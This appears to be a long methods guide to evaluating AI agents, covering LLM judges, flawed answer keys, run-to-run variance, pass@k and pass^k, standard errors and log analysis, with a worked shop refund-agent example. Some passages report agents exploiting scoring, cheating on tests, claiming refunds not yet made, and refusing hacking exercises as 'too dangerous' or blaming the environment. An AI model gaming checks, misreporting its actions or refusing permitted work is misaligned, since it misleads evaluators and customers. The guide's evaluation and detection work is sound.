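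People also worry that a model will grade its own writing too leniently. Husain and Shankar accept in the hamel.dev guide that research has found such bias, but they think a team can usually use the same model as agent and judge, because the judge answers a narrow question rather than doing the agent's job, and the team can measure how well its answers match the expert's. This is reasonable as long as the labelled transcripts come from the agent that the judge will grade. It's less reassuring when the shop compares agents built on different models, because leniency towards one of them would skew the results.

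An AI judge's accuracy can depend on whether a person or a model wrote the text it grades. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, formally tested whether a judge based on GPT-5.4-mini could stand in for a human reviewer. The judge passed when people had written the solutions but failed when language models had, and its correlation with human grades for the correctness of the result fell from 0.76 to 0.62. The drop need not mean that the judge favours model writing, since a fluent wrong answer may be harder to grade. A team that validated the judge on human writing and then used it on model outputs would have overestimated its accuracy.

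### The case for LLM judges

*BenGER* also contains some of the best evidence in favour of judges. On average, the judge's grade was 0.01 points below the mean of the human reviewers, while the highest and lowest human grades for the same solution were 23.9 points apart. The small average difference can hide larger errors, because grades that are too high and too low cancel out. The spread among reviewers is more important, because a student whose solution went to a strict reviewer could have lost far more points than the judge's average error would suggest. HealthBench's grader also agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another.

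A team therefore has to compare the judge with the grading it would otherwise get, not with a perfect grader. The shop's expert can't read 500 transcripts after every small change, so without a judge the shop would probably grade a few dozen, or none. A judge can apply the same instructions to every transcript overnight, and engineers can read its reasons when they doubt a grade. Even the illustrative judge, which misses a fifth of the failures, would find most of the transcripts that a person should review.

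Researchers often validate judges against human scores, but *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) warns against relying too heavily on this agreement, because it may be unclear what the human scores measure. For example, researchers often test judges on SummEval, a set of summaries with human ratings. The original annotators rated the fluency of individual sentences from 1 to 5 while comparing five summaries side by side. Of three later papers that tested judges on these ratings, one gave the judge the original definition of fluency, another wrote its own, and the third gave none. The scales ranged from three points to a hundred. A judge could therefore match the human ratings without anyone knowing which quality its scores reflected.

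### When experts disagree

Suppose a second expert labels some of the shop's 200 transcripts and disagrees with the first on one in ten of those. The judge can't match both experts on those transcripts, so the shop has to find out why the experts differ before it counts a mismatch as the judge's error.

Sometimes one expert has made a mistake, such as reading $46 as $64, and will change her label as soon as somebody points it out. The shop can estimate how often this happens by asking her to relabel 30 of her transcripts a few weeks later, without seeing her old labels.

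In other cases, experts read the transcript correctly but disagree because the criterion is vague. If the agent writes "You should see the money soon", one expert may read this as a polite phrase and the other as a promise that the shop doesn't offer. The hamel.dev guide advises experts to label independently, then meet to work out which part of the rubric caused the difference and what rule would settle the next case. They add the rule and relabel every transcript it affects. If they still disagree, one expert decides and records the reason.

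In other disagreements, any extra rule would have to take a side. One expert may find a one-line apology efficient while the other finds it cold. Both have read the reply correctly and understand the criterion, and customers would probably differ in the same way. Requiring apologies to have two sentences would make the experts agree, but it wouldn't show that the first expert was wrong. To test for this kind of disagreement, the shop can let each expert read the other's reasons. If neither changes her mind and no clearer wording satisfies both, they probably differ in values or experience.

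Taking a majority vote hides disagreement between reviewers. Suppose five reviewers label the 200 transcripts, agree unanimously on 150 and split three to two on the other 50. A judge that matched every majority label would score 100% for accuracy, even though it disagreed with 100 of the 1,000 individual votes. The correction formula would also treat the 50 contested labels as certain.

The loss is worse if the same people are always outvoted. The LLJ Cards checklist by Chehbouni and colleagues cites research in which annotators familiar with gang-related activity disagreed strongly with those who weren't. If most annotators lack that knowledge, a majority label will record their mistake and discard the informed view. The checklist also cites evidence that annotators' demographics affect what they label as hate speech. The shop might find that the two reviewers who deal with customers writing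 in a second language keep failing replies full of idioms, which the other three pass. It should keep the individual votes and report the judge's accuracy separately for unanimous and split cases.

### One trusted expert or a panel

Husain and Shankar would avoid most of this by giving one expert the final say, which they argue removes conflicts between labels and stops a team from getting stuck in debate. If a team thinks it needs five specialists to judge one conversation, they suggest that the product's scope may be too broad. They make an exception for large organisations and companies that work across several cultures, which may need several annotators and should measure the agreement between them.

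This advice works well for the shop's refund policy, because the shop decides what it promises customers. If the expert says that "soon" is an acceptable promise and the manager agrees, then it is acceptable. The advice is weaker when the expert's decision can't make the label correct. A doctor who says that two medicines are safe together may be wrong, and if nobody else labels the case, the judge will learn the mistake and then score well for repeating it. Labels for how customers feel about an apology have the same problem, since the expert can only guess.

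Panels cost more, and a panel of people who know little about refunds can agree on the wrong answer. Anthropic recommends writing tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict, but a team that asks only one expert can't tell whether its tasks meet that standard. The shop could sensibly compromise by letting its expert decide the criteria and label all 200 transcripts, while a second person labels 50 of them without seeing the expert's labels. If their kappa is 0.70, the judge's 0.69 is about as much agreement as the shop can expect from a competent colleague, but if it is 0.95, the judge's grading still has a lot of room to improve.

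### When the answer key is wrong

Experts also write the answers that code graders use, and the code will repeat any mistake in them every time it runs. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, using answers supplied by the experts who contributed the problems. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's Codex harness, at first appeared to have failed several problems that it had solved. The organisers looked more closely, consulted the experts and found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. After the experts corrected these, the agent's answer matched theirs in every such case, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

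Physicists can write the same formula in many equivalent ways, and the organisers had worried that an LLM judge would make mistakes when comparing them. They therefore gave the agents values for the physical quantities and asked for numbers, which code can compare. This avoided errors by a judge, but the answer key could still be wrong. An analysis after the final runs also found two problems that didn't fully specify which conventions to use, so the organisers widened the key to accept the choices the agents had made. Another agent could still be marked wrong for using a valid convention that the key didn't include.

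*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a December 2025 post by the benchmark's maintainers, explains why Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95%. Changing the harness to Claude Code raised the score to 78%, and corrections to the benchmark accounted for the rest. About two thirds of the increase was therefore unrelated to grading.

To allow for small differences between correct answers, the maintainers had run each task three times by hand and accepted any answer within a range calculated from the three results. But where all three results were identical, the range was a single value, so the grader rejected answers over tiny rounding differences. Other tasks had more than one valid reading. The maintainers checked eight affected tasks by hand and marked the agent's answers correct. They removed a ninth because its data was no longer online.

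Most of these faults went unnoticed until agents were good enough to expose them. When the maintainers built the benchmark, the best agent scored about 20%, so a wrong rejection was hard to spot among the real failures. Stronger agents also solved tasks by correct methods that the maintainers hadn't expected. As a system improves, a growing share of its remaining failures may be the grader's fault. If one task in 100 is broken, a perfect agent scores 99%, and an agent that is right 99% of the time fails about as often because of broken tasks as because of its own mistakes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the results' sensitivity to potentially broken tasks as one reason METR doesn't estimate how long a task agents can complete with 99% reliability.

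A grading error does more damage when it affects some models more than others, because it can change which model comes out ahead. One example is the METR tasks that, according to Anthropic, penalised models for following the instructions. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) announced a revised set of tasks. METR had removed 15 of the original 170 and updated 53, although 13 of the updates changed only the estimate of how long people need. It usually made the other changes because the description was confusing, the scoring had errors, or agents could easily pass by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the work.

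The people who corrected TheoPhysEval and CORE-Bench mainly looked for errors among an agent's failures. Such a search can only raise the score, because it misses undeserved passes. The CORE-Bench maintainers mention that TauBench, a customer-service benchmark, once counted empty responses as successes, and Caban cites a finding that agents that did nothing passed 38% of a benchmark's airline tasks. METR also looks for undeserved passes. It uses language models, keyword searches and its own staff to flag runs that may have exploited the scoring, and several people review the flagged runs before changing any score. The shop could have its expert read all 90 of its failed trials and a random 90 of the 410 passes, without telling her which are which. If she would fail nine of those passes, about 41 of the 410 probably don't deserve their grade.

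## Repeating the evaluation and reading the variation

Suppose the shop has corrected its grading mistakes and found that 410 of the 500 trials passed. The next night it runs the same agent on the same 100 tasks, again with five trials each, and 395 pass. The pass rate has fallen from 82% to 79%, although nobody has changed anything. To tell whether a new version of its agent is better, the shop first needs to know how much the score varies when the agent stays the same.

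Repeating a trial means giving the agent the same task again from a clean start, which shows how much its behaviour varies between attempts. Rerunning the evaluation means doing all the tasks again at another time. This can reveal problems that extra trials in the same run would miss because they share the same conditions. For example, if the model's servers were overloaded during a run of 500 trials, all the results could suffer and still agree closely with one another. Reproducing an evaluation means that another team runs it on its own machines, often with its own code. If that team gets a different score, the difference can expose an important detail that the original team never wrote down.

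### Why identical runs differ

One random choice of words early in a long task can affect everything after it. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) compares two runs in which a model had to add a function to Django, a package for building websites. The model's reasoning was identical for the first 93 tokens, but then it wrote "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, it guessed which file it needed and later put the new code in the wrong place. In the second, it searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

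Both runs used a temperature of zero, which doesn't remove the effect of server batching. Willison (2025) quotes Thinking Machines' conclusion that batching is the main reason the outputs of nearly all hosted models still vary, whatever type of chip they run on.

Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models in each of two harnesses, with two temperature settings for each pair, and ran each of the 12 configurations ten times on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero never reduced the variation and sometimes increased it. It also cut one model's success rate in one harness from 31.4% to 20.4%, so a team that lowers the temperature only to get steadier scores may test a worse agent than the one it plans to use.

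Scores also vary with the company that hosts the model. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, tested several open models through different hosting companies and found that the host affected every model's scores. Some hosts returned empty replies or cut them off early, and one didn't receive the setting for how much the model should reason, so the model performed the same at all three levels. Epoch AI counted any error that remained after three retries as a failure, which it doesn't normally do in its published results, so part of the gap reflects unreliable service rather than worse answers. The interface through which a program connects to a model can also affect scores. The developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on a customer-service benchmark between its own interface and a standard one.

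The computer an agent runs on can also change its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment with Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of technical tasks such as building software from source code. Anthropic kept the model, harness and tasks the same and changed only the computing resources. Under the strictest limits, where a task was shut down as soon as it exceeded its allowance, 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors. Without limits, 0.5% did, and the success rate was 6 percentage points higher.

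Fewer crashes explain only part of the 6 points. Raising the allowance to three times the recommended level prevented many crashes but barely changed the success rate, because most of the affected attempts would have failed anyway. Above that level, the agent began to solve tasks in ways that had been impossible before, such as installing large software packages, so the resource limit changed what the test measured. Anthropic has also noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, though it hasn't measured this formally.

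Trials can also affect one another, as when Claude read what earlier attempts had left in git, a tool that saves the history of changes to code. If the shop forgot to reset its order database, the $64 refund from the first kettle trial would still be there in the second, so an agent that did nothing would meet the criterion of exactly one refund in the final database. Anthropic warns that if several trials fail because the same machine runs out of memory, they aren't independent evidence about the agent.

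### What to record for a rerun

Another team can't repeat the shop's procedure with only the 82% result and a list of tasks. The table combines advice from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science with findings from the experiments on hosting and computing resources.

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Model version, hosting company, type of connection and dates | The same model can perform differently elsewhere or after an update |
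| Temperature, reasoning effort, output limit and safeguards | Each can change the agent's answers |
| Agent's instructions, policy text, tools and harness version | The score belongs to all of them together |
| Tasks, starting database and reset procedure | Leftover data can help or hurt the next trial |
| Memory, processor and time limits, and how the system enforces them | A strict limit can stop a solution that would have worked |
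| Grading code, or the judge's model, prompt and logs | Another grader may give the same transcript a different grade |
| Number of trials, errors, retries and missing tasks | Two teams may have averaged over different sets of attempts |
| Full transcripts and the purpose of each run | Readers can check the grades and tell a practice run from the final one |

The last two rows are easy to neglect. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI evaluated two of its models on only 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks because of infrastructure problems. A reader who didn't know this might compare the results with scores on all 500. If a team keeps several runs without labelling them, someone may later report the best one as if it were the only one.

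Good records let people repeat the procedure, but they don't guarantee the same answers. Even for GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test with 198 questions, popular software packages use different prompts and default temperatures. Epoch AI tried several combinations with one model and got average scores from 74% to 80%, but scores varied in this range even when it changed nothing. A team that gets 75% where another got 79% hasn't necessarily failed to reproduce the result. It needs to compare the gap with the variation expected between repeated runs.

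### pass@k and pass^k

If the shop could run each task thousands of times and learn its exact pass rate, it might find that 60 tasks always pass and the other 40, including the cracked kettle, pass half the time. The agent's true pass rate on the 100 tasks would then be 80%. The first run, at 82%, would have been slightly lucky, and the second, at 79%, slightly unlucky.

People use two measures to describe what happens over several attempts. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, averaged over the tasks. *pass^k* is the chance that all *k* succeed. With three attempts, the 60 easy tasks always count as successes on both measures. Each uncertain task has a 12.5% chance of failing three times in a row (0.5³) and the same chance of passing three times in a row. This gives

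pass@3 = 0.60 × 1 + 0.40 × 0.875 = 95%

pass^3 = 0.60 × 1 + 0.40 × 0.125 = 65%

If every task has an 80% pass rate, the chance of at least one success in three attempts is 99.2% (1 − 0.2³), and the chance of three in a row is 51.2% (0.8³). These figures are wrong if the pass rate varies between tasks, even if it averages 80%.

The error can be much larger with real tasks. In one of Bjarnason and colleagues' configurations, the agent's average success rate was 34.4%. If all the tasks had been equally hard, it would have solved about 88% of them at least once in five attempts, and 0.5% all five times. The measured figures were 52.9% and 15.5%, because the agent almost always failed many of the tasks and reliably solved others.

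The shop doesn't know the true pass rates, so it has to estimate these measures from five trials per task. In the first run, the kettle task passed four times and failed once. There are ten ways to choose three of those five trials, and four of them leave out the failure, so the task's estimated pass^3 is 40%. Its estimated pass@3 is 100%, because every choice of three includes a success. Bjarnason and colleagues use this method and average the results over the tasks. Cubing each task's observed pass rate instead would overestimate pass^3 on average.

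Which measure is more useful depends on whether failed attempts can be discarded. A programmer who can test three proposed fixes and keep the one that works may care most about pass@3. The shop can't send three refunds and keep the best one, so pass^3 is more relevant. It estimates how often three customers with the same problem would all get the right result.

### How uncertain is the 80%?

A *standard error* is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value. About 95% of estimates fall within two standard errors of the true value. The shop's pass rate has two different standard errors because it could be an estimate of either of two true values.

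The first is the agent's pass rate on these 100 tasks. The only uncertainty comes from the 40 tasks that sometimes fail. A single attempt at one of them has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and an average of five attempts has a variance of 0.05. The standard error of the average over all 100 tasks is

√(40 × 0.05) / 100 = 1.4 percentage points

Scores of 82% and 79% are both well within two standard errors of 80%, so the drop between the two nights needs no further explanation.

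The second possible target is the agent's pass rate on the wider population of requests from which the shop drew its tasks. Another random 100 requests might include 35 or 45 uncertain ones instead of 40. The shop therefore has to add the variation between tasks. Sixty tasks are 0.2 above the average pass rate and 40 are 0.3 below it, which gives a variance of 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.3² = 0.06. The randomness of the trials adds 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02, so the standard error is

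√((0.06 + 0.02) / 100) = 2.8 percentage points

The shop can estimate this figure without knowing any true pass rates. It can calculate the average for each task, find the standard deviation of the 100 averages and divide that by √100.

A common shortcut treats all 500 trials as independent, which gives a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.8 points. This overstates the uncertainty for the 100 tasks alone, because the formula treats every trial as if it could pass or fail, but 60 of the tasks always pass. For the wider population, 1.8 points is too small, because the shortcut counts five attempts at the kettle task as if they were requests from five different customers. The figure would be right for 500 different tasks with one trial each.

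Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, had already set out these methods and warned against pooling repeated answers. He also showed that tasks may not be independent. DROP, a reading test, asks several questions about each passage, and a model that misreads a passage may get many of them wrong. For one Anthropic model, grouping the questions by passage raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. If the shop made its 100 tasks by rewriting 20 original requests, such as by changing a cracked kettle to a cracked teapot, it would have to group the variants of each request in the same way.

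The 2.8 points also apply only to requests with the same mix as the test, not to live traffic, and a standard error can't account for types of customer the shop left out of the test.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published in February as AI 800-3, names the two targets. *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on a fixed set of questions, and *generalised accuracy* is performance on all the questions that could have been in that set. The shop's 1.4 points apply to benchmark accuracy and its 2.8 points to generalised accuracy.

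Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a varied set of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (which covers several languages). They compared simple averages with a *generalised linear mixed model*, a statistical method that jointly estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty. Both methods gave similar scores for generalised accuracy, but the statistical model gave narrower confidence intervals because it makes more assumptions, for example about how difficulty varies between questions. If those assumptions are wrong, the intervals may be too narrow, although the method provides some ways to check the assumptions.

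Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. In that case, a buyer can tell which model did better on the published questions, but not yet which would do better on new questions of the same kind. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, says evaluators often report one accuracy figure without specifying whether it is benchmark or generalised accuracy.

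The method also separates differences in difficulty between questions from variation in a model's answers to the same question, which an average doesn't distinguish. Some of the models in the study scored about 83% on both a set of word problems about tables and a set of logic problems. On the table problems, the questions differed more in difficulty and the models tended to get the same ones right each time, while on the logic problems their answers to the same question varied more. The table results are closer to those of the shop's agent, with its 60 dependable tasks, and the logic results are closer to those of an agent that passes every task 80% of the time.

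The difficulty estimates were only weakly related to the difficulty labels that the question writers had given on GPQA-Diamond. The models may struggle with different things from people, or the labels may be wrong. When a question turns out far harder than expected, its answer key is worth checking.

### Comparing two versions of the agent

Suppose the engineers produce a new version that still passes the 60 easy tasks every time and now passes the other 40 60% of the time. Its true pass rate is 84%, 4 points higher than the old version's. Would five trials per task be enough to detect the improvement?

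If the shop compares only the two overall scores, it combines their separate standard errors, 2.8 points for the old version and 2.4 for the new one:

√(2.8² + 2.4²) = 3.7 percentage points

An observed gain of 4 points would have a 95% confidence interval from about −3 to +11, so the new version could easily be worse. But this calculation allows for the chance that one version got easier tasks, when both had the same ones. The shop can instead subtract the old version's pass rate from the new version's on each task, then calculate the standard error of the 100 differences. In this *paired* comparison, most of the variation between tasks cancels out, because the two versions tend to do well on the same tasks. The standard error falls to 2.0 points, and the interval narrows to about 0 to +8.

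That result is still borderline. With five trials per task, the shop would detect a true 4-point gain only about half the time at the usual 5% significance level. With ten trials, the paired standard error is 1.5 points and the interval runs from about 1 to 7 points. By Miller's formula, the shop would need 11 trials per task to detect the gain 80% of the time. It should choose the number before the run, because if it keeps adding trials until the new version looks better, it will eventually get that result by chance.

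Gains of this size are common in AI research. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many complete runs of SWE-bench Verified each agent would need for a team to detect an improvement 80% of the time. With typical variation, a 2-point gain takes about nine runs and a 1-point gain about 36. They compared overall scores from repeated runs, so comparing results task by task might take fewer. Their figures are also specific to the benchmark's 500 tasks and the variation they saw, so *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises teams to measure the variation in their own setting before calling a small gain an improvement.

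Even a careful paired comparison can go wrong if the shop tests the old version on Monday and the new one on Tuesday. A slow server on Monday could affect all the old version's trials, and the standard error would not account for this shared effect because it reflects only the differences between tasks and trials. The shop can reduce this risk by alternating the versions on the same machines and repeating the comparison on another day. Anthropic recommends being sceptical of gaps of less than 3 points on public leaderboards for coding agents until the setups are documented and matched.

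### More trials or more tasks?

The shop can spend extra money on repeating its existing tasks or writing new ones. The table shows how the standard errors change if the new tasks come from the same population. The trial counts are for each version of the agent.

| Tasks | Trials per task | Total trials | Standard error of the old version's pass rate | Standard error of the paired difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
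| 100 | 5 | 500 | 2.8 points | 2.0 points |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 1.8 points | 2.0 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 2.6 points | 1.5 points |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 2.0 points | 1.4 points |

Adding tasks improves predictions of how the agent will do on new requests much more than adding trials does. Doubling the tasks lowers the standard error from 2.8 to 2.0 points, while doubling the trials lowers it only to 2.6. Even an unlimited number of trials would leave it at 2.4, because the shop would still have tested the agent on only 100 requests.

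Ten trials on each of the 100 existing tasks are nearly as good for comparing these two versions as five trials on each of 200 tasks. The new version improves on all 40 uncertain tasks by the same amount, so most of the remaining uncertainty comes from randomness in the trials. Running the old tasks again also takes less work than writing another 100 and getting experts to agree on the answers.

This would change if the new version helped with some requests and hurt others. Suppose it always passed 24 of the 40 uncertain tasks and always failed the other 16. Its pass rate would still be 84%, but the paired standard error would be 3.4 points with five trials and 3.3 with ten. The main uncertainty would be whether requests that improved were more common in the wider population than requests that got worse, and only new tasks could answer that. The shop should look at the differences task by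 task before deciding how to spend its money.

Running many trials can still be useful for studying one task closely. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) ran each pairing of a coding agent and a model 52 times on a single task and measured the quality of the result instead of grading it pass or fail. This shows in detail how much the results vary on that task, but not how the agents would do on others.

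Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce the number of trials needed. If a temperature of zero made 20 of the shop's uncertain tasks always pass and the other 20 always fail, the pass rate would stay at 80% and all five trials of each task would give the same result. But the standard error for the wider population would rise from 2.8 to 4.0 points, because randomness within tasks would have turned into larger differences between tasks.

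### Consistency as a quality of the agent

Variation makes scores harder to read, and it also matters to customers. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that receives the same refund request five times, approves it three times and denies it twice. Two customers with identical requests could get different answers, which could damage the company's reputation and perhaps expose it to legal claims.

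Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University use "reliability" to describe an agent's behaviour, not the consistency of scores or grades. They divide it into four parts: whether the agent behaves the same way each time, whether it copes with rephrased requests and technical faults, whether its confidence predicts its success, and how much harm its failures do. They measure the consistency of outcomes by calculating (2*p* − 1)² for each task, where *p* is the task's pass rate, and averaging over the tasks. A task the agent always passes or always fails scores 1, and one it passes half the time scores 0.

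The shop's agent would score 0.60 based on its true pass rates. An agent that passed every task 80% of the time would score only 0.36, although the two have the same overall pass rate. But the measure needs many trials to be accurate. In five trials, a task with a true pass rate of 50% can't pass exactly half the time, so it scores 0.2 on average instead of 0. The shop's agent would score about 0.68 if estimated from five trials.

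The Princeton group ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks, five times each. The group left out 24 of the customer-service benchmark's original 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them. Accuracy rose substantially over the period, but the overall reliability score improved only a little, with moderate gains in customer service and almost none on the assistant tasks. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it in every run. They tended to choose similar kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. In customer service, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

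These results support measuring consistency separately, but the size of the gap between accuracy and reliability is less certain. The overall score weights consistency, robustness and predictability equally, and a different weighting could show a different trend. The researchers used only one harness for each benchmark, and a language model judged the rule violations. The researchers also set the temperature to zero wherever they could, which may make agents look more consistent than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy.

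Most agents still fail often enough for the pattern of failures to matter, though Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that never failed would also be perfectly consistent. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that use business software, gives an example from an expense-reimbursement task. One model scored 0.80 in its first run and 0.10 in its third, while another scored 0.10 in all three. The second model did worse, but its failure was easy to reproduce and study.

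For this reason, Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommends reporting how much the results vary on each task as well as the average. If an agent passed 80% of the time because it always failed the same 20 of the shop's tasks, the shop could look for what those requests had in common and send similar ones to its staff. The real agent also passes 80% of the time, but its failures are spread over 40 tasks that it handles correctly half the time. A successful kettle refund today therefore gives little assurance that the next one will succeed.

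## Using results to explain and change behaviour

Suppose the shop runs its 100 tasks a third time and gets 400 passes and 100 failures, which matches the agent's true pass rate of 80%. The engineers want fewer failures, but they can't tell from the score whether to rewrite the instructions, repair a tool or pay for a better model. Wynne and Ududec (2025), in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, describe the same problem at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Somebody has to read the transcripts to find out whether engineers could get a model to solve more tasks and how much work that would take, because a pass rate alone doesn't show either.

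### Reading the failures

*Error analysis* turns transcripts into a list of problems, with a count for each. Husain and Shankar's guide on hamel.dev adapts the method from qualitative research. An expert reads each transcript and writes a free-form note about what went wrong, such as "said the money was on its way, never called the refund tool". She usually notes only the first failure, because one early mistake can cause several later ones. An agent that looks up the wrong order will probably also quote the wrong price and refund the wrong amount, so noting all three errors would count one fault three times. She then groups similar notes and counts the transcripts in each group.

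While she reads, she should record problems without trying to explain them. According to the guide, people write better notes and get through more transcripts this way. She should also record problems that aren't the model's fault. For example, if an agent tells a customer that an order has shipped but gives no tracking link, she should note the missing link even if the agent has no tool for fetching one.

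A language model can help with the reading, but Husain and Shankar want the expert to annotate at least 30 transcripts first, because early suggestions could bias her. The model can then search the rest for similar cases, and she accepts or rejects each one. She stops when new transcripts no longer reveal new kinds of failure or change the existing groups. Husain and Shankar recommend reviewing at least 100 transcripts, while OpenAI suggests reviewing 50 to 100 outputs from an early version of a system.

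This stopping rule works well for common faults but can miss rare ones. A fault that occurs in 1% of transcripts has a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of 100. If a rare fault would be very costly, such as a refund to a stranger's card, the shop should search for it separately.

The shop's expert reads all 100 failed trials, which takes five hours at three minutes each. Her counts and the shop's other numbers are illustrative.

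| What went wrong first | Failed trials | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The agent claimed a refund before it was processed | 45 | Change the instructions, or have code hold the reply until the refund tool confirms |
| The agent misread the policy | 30 | Rewrite the confusing passages, or let code work out the return deadline |
| A tool was broken | 15 | Repair the tool and tell the agent what to do when it fails |
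| The task was ambiguous | 10 | Correct the task and leave the agent alone |

A better model might misread the policy less often, but it can't fix an order lookup that never responds. The ambiguous tasks, such as the one about the opened headphones, are a fault in the evaluation.

Suppose the 10 ambiguous failures come from four tasks, and the other 10 trials of those tasks passed. Removing the four tasks leaves 390 passes in 480 trials, so the pass rate rises to about 81% even though the agent hasn't changed. The passes have to be removed too, because an agent that happened to pick the recorded answer hasn't shown that it can handle the request. The shop keeps these tasks until it has compared the next score with 80%, and then corrects them in a new version of the evaluation.

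### From a count to a cause

The expert found a broken tool in 15 of the failed trials, but this doesn't establish that the broken tool caused the failures, because the expert read no successful trials for comparison.

Suppose a search of the 400 passes finds the same tool error in 60 of them. Then the tool broke in 75 trials, of which 15 failed, and worked in the other 425, of which 85 failed. The failure rate is 20% in both groups. Perhaps the agent usually just tries again after the error, and the 15 trials failed because of a later fault, which the expert didn't note because she had stopped at the first one. In that case, repairing the tool might not turn any failures into passes.

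Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, recommend first checking how common a behaviour is among passes and among failures. They then suggest estimating its effect with a *risk ratio*, which is the chance of success with the behaviour divided by the chance without it. Here the ratio is 1, but the broken tool could still be causing failures. If it breaks mostly on easy requests, the higher success rate on those requests may hide the damage. Kirgis and colleagues therefore advise against causal claims without an experiment or something close to one. The shop could run an experiment by switching the tool off in a random half of the trials.

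The early refund claims need a different experiment. The engineers notice a line in the agent's instructions telling it to reassure customers straight away, and they suspect the agent obeys by announcing refunds it hasn't made. *An LLM-as-Judge Won't Save The Product*, an essay on product evaluation, recommends deciding in advance which results would confirm or refute such a hypothesis, and including a baseline. So the engineers remove only that line and predict that early claims will fall while the other groups stay about the same. Then they run the old and new versions on the same tasks, alternating between them.

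The old version again makes 45 early claims, and the new one makes 25. The other groups of failures stay at 30, 15 and 10, so the new version passes 420 of 500 trials. This is the 84% version whose overall gain was hard to separate from chance.

Looking at the groups separately strengthens the evidence. If lighter server load that night had caused the improvement, tool failures would probably have fallen too. The count of early claims is also less noisy than the overall score. A gain of 20 trials is about two standard errors for the overall pass rate. For early claims alone, it is about 2.7 standard errors, assuming the fault is equally likely on each of the agent's 40 uncertain tasks.

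The engineers were right to run the old version again. They had chosen early claims because that group was the largest, and the largest group in any run is often large partly by chance. Its count would then tend to fall in the next run even if nobody had changed anything.

The remaining 25 early claims need another explanation, but the shop can act before it finds one. It could add code that holds back any message about a refund until the refund tool confirms the refund. This would stop almost all of the early claims, whatever causes them. The shop would still have to rerun the tasks, because an agent that never calls the tool would now leave the customer waiting for a reply.

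### Searching the logs at scale

An expert can read 100 refund conversations in a day, but an agent that works for hours may take thousands of steps in a single trial. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, warns that spot checks may miss infrequent behaviour such as cheating. Evaluators therefore use software to search their records, a practice they call *log analysis*.

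Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, set out a procedure that UK AISI, CAISI and several other evaluators developed together. CAISI contributed lessons from its own research, which included finding agents that cheat on tests (*Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*). In this procedure, researchers define a purpose, organise the logs and read some of them. They then narrow the question to something they can detect, build a *scanner* to detect it, check the scanner against human labels and use the results. A scanner can be a text search or a language model with a rubric.

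Their worked example began with a disappointing score for agents on Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking exercises that each hide a piece of text for the agent to find. They read some of the low-scoring transcripts and found that agents sometimes declined a step as "too dangerous" or gave up halfway. Searching for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" missed many refusals because the models phrased them in so many ways.

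The researchers then had a language model sort each transcript into one of four categories: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal and persistent refusal. When checked on 400 samples, it chose the right category 99% of the time. They also found agents that had abandoned the exercise and blamed an unsolvable task or a faulty environment, so they widened "indirect refusal" to cover these cases.

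The low score therefore reflected the agents' willingness as well as their skill. The number of refusals doesn't show how many exercises the agents would otherwise have solved, so the researchers suggest rerunning the affected exercises. Dubois and colleagues also stress that exploring logs isn't rigorous evidence by itself, and that conclusions need statistics across many transcripts.

Kirgis and colleagues analysed the logs of 13 models on the airline tasks of τ-bench, a benchmark much closer to the shop's. They looked for tasks that nearly every agent failed and for tasks on which stronger agents did worse than weaker ones. They gave language models the full record and the expected answer, but not the grade, and asked them whether the agent should have passed. People then checked each task by hand.

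Half of the 50 tasks were faulty. Nine had expected answers that contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. The agents' average pass^5 was 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 sound ones. These figures imply that the agents almost never passed a faulty task five times in a row.

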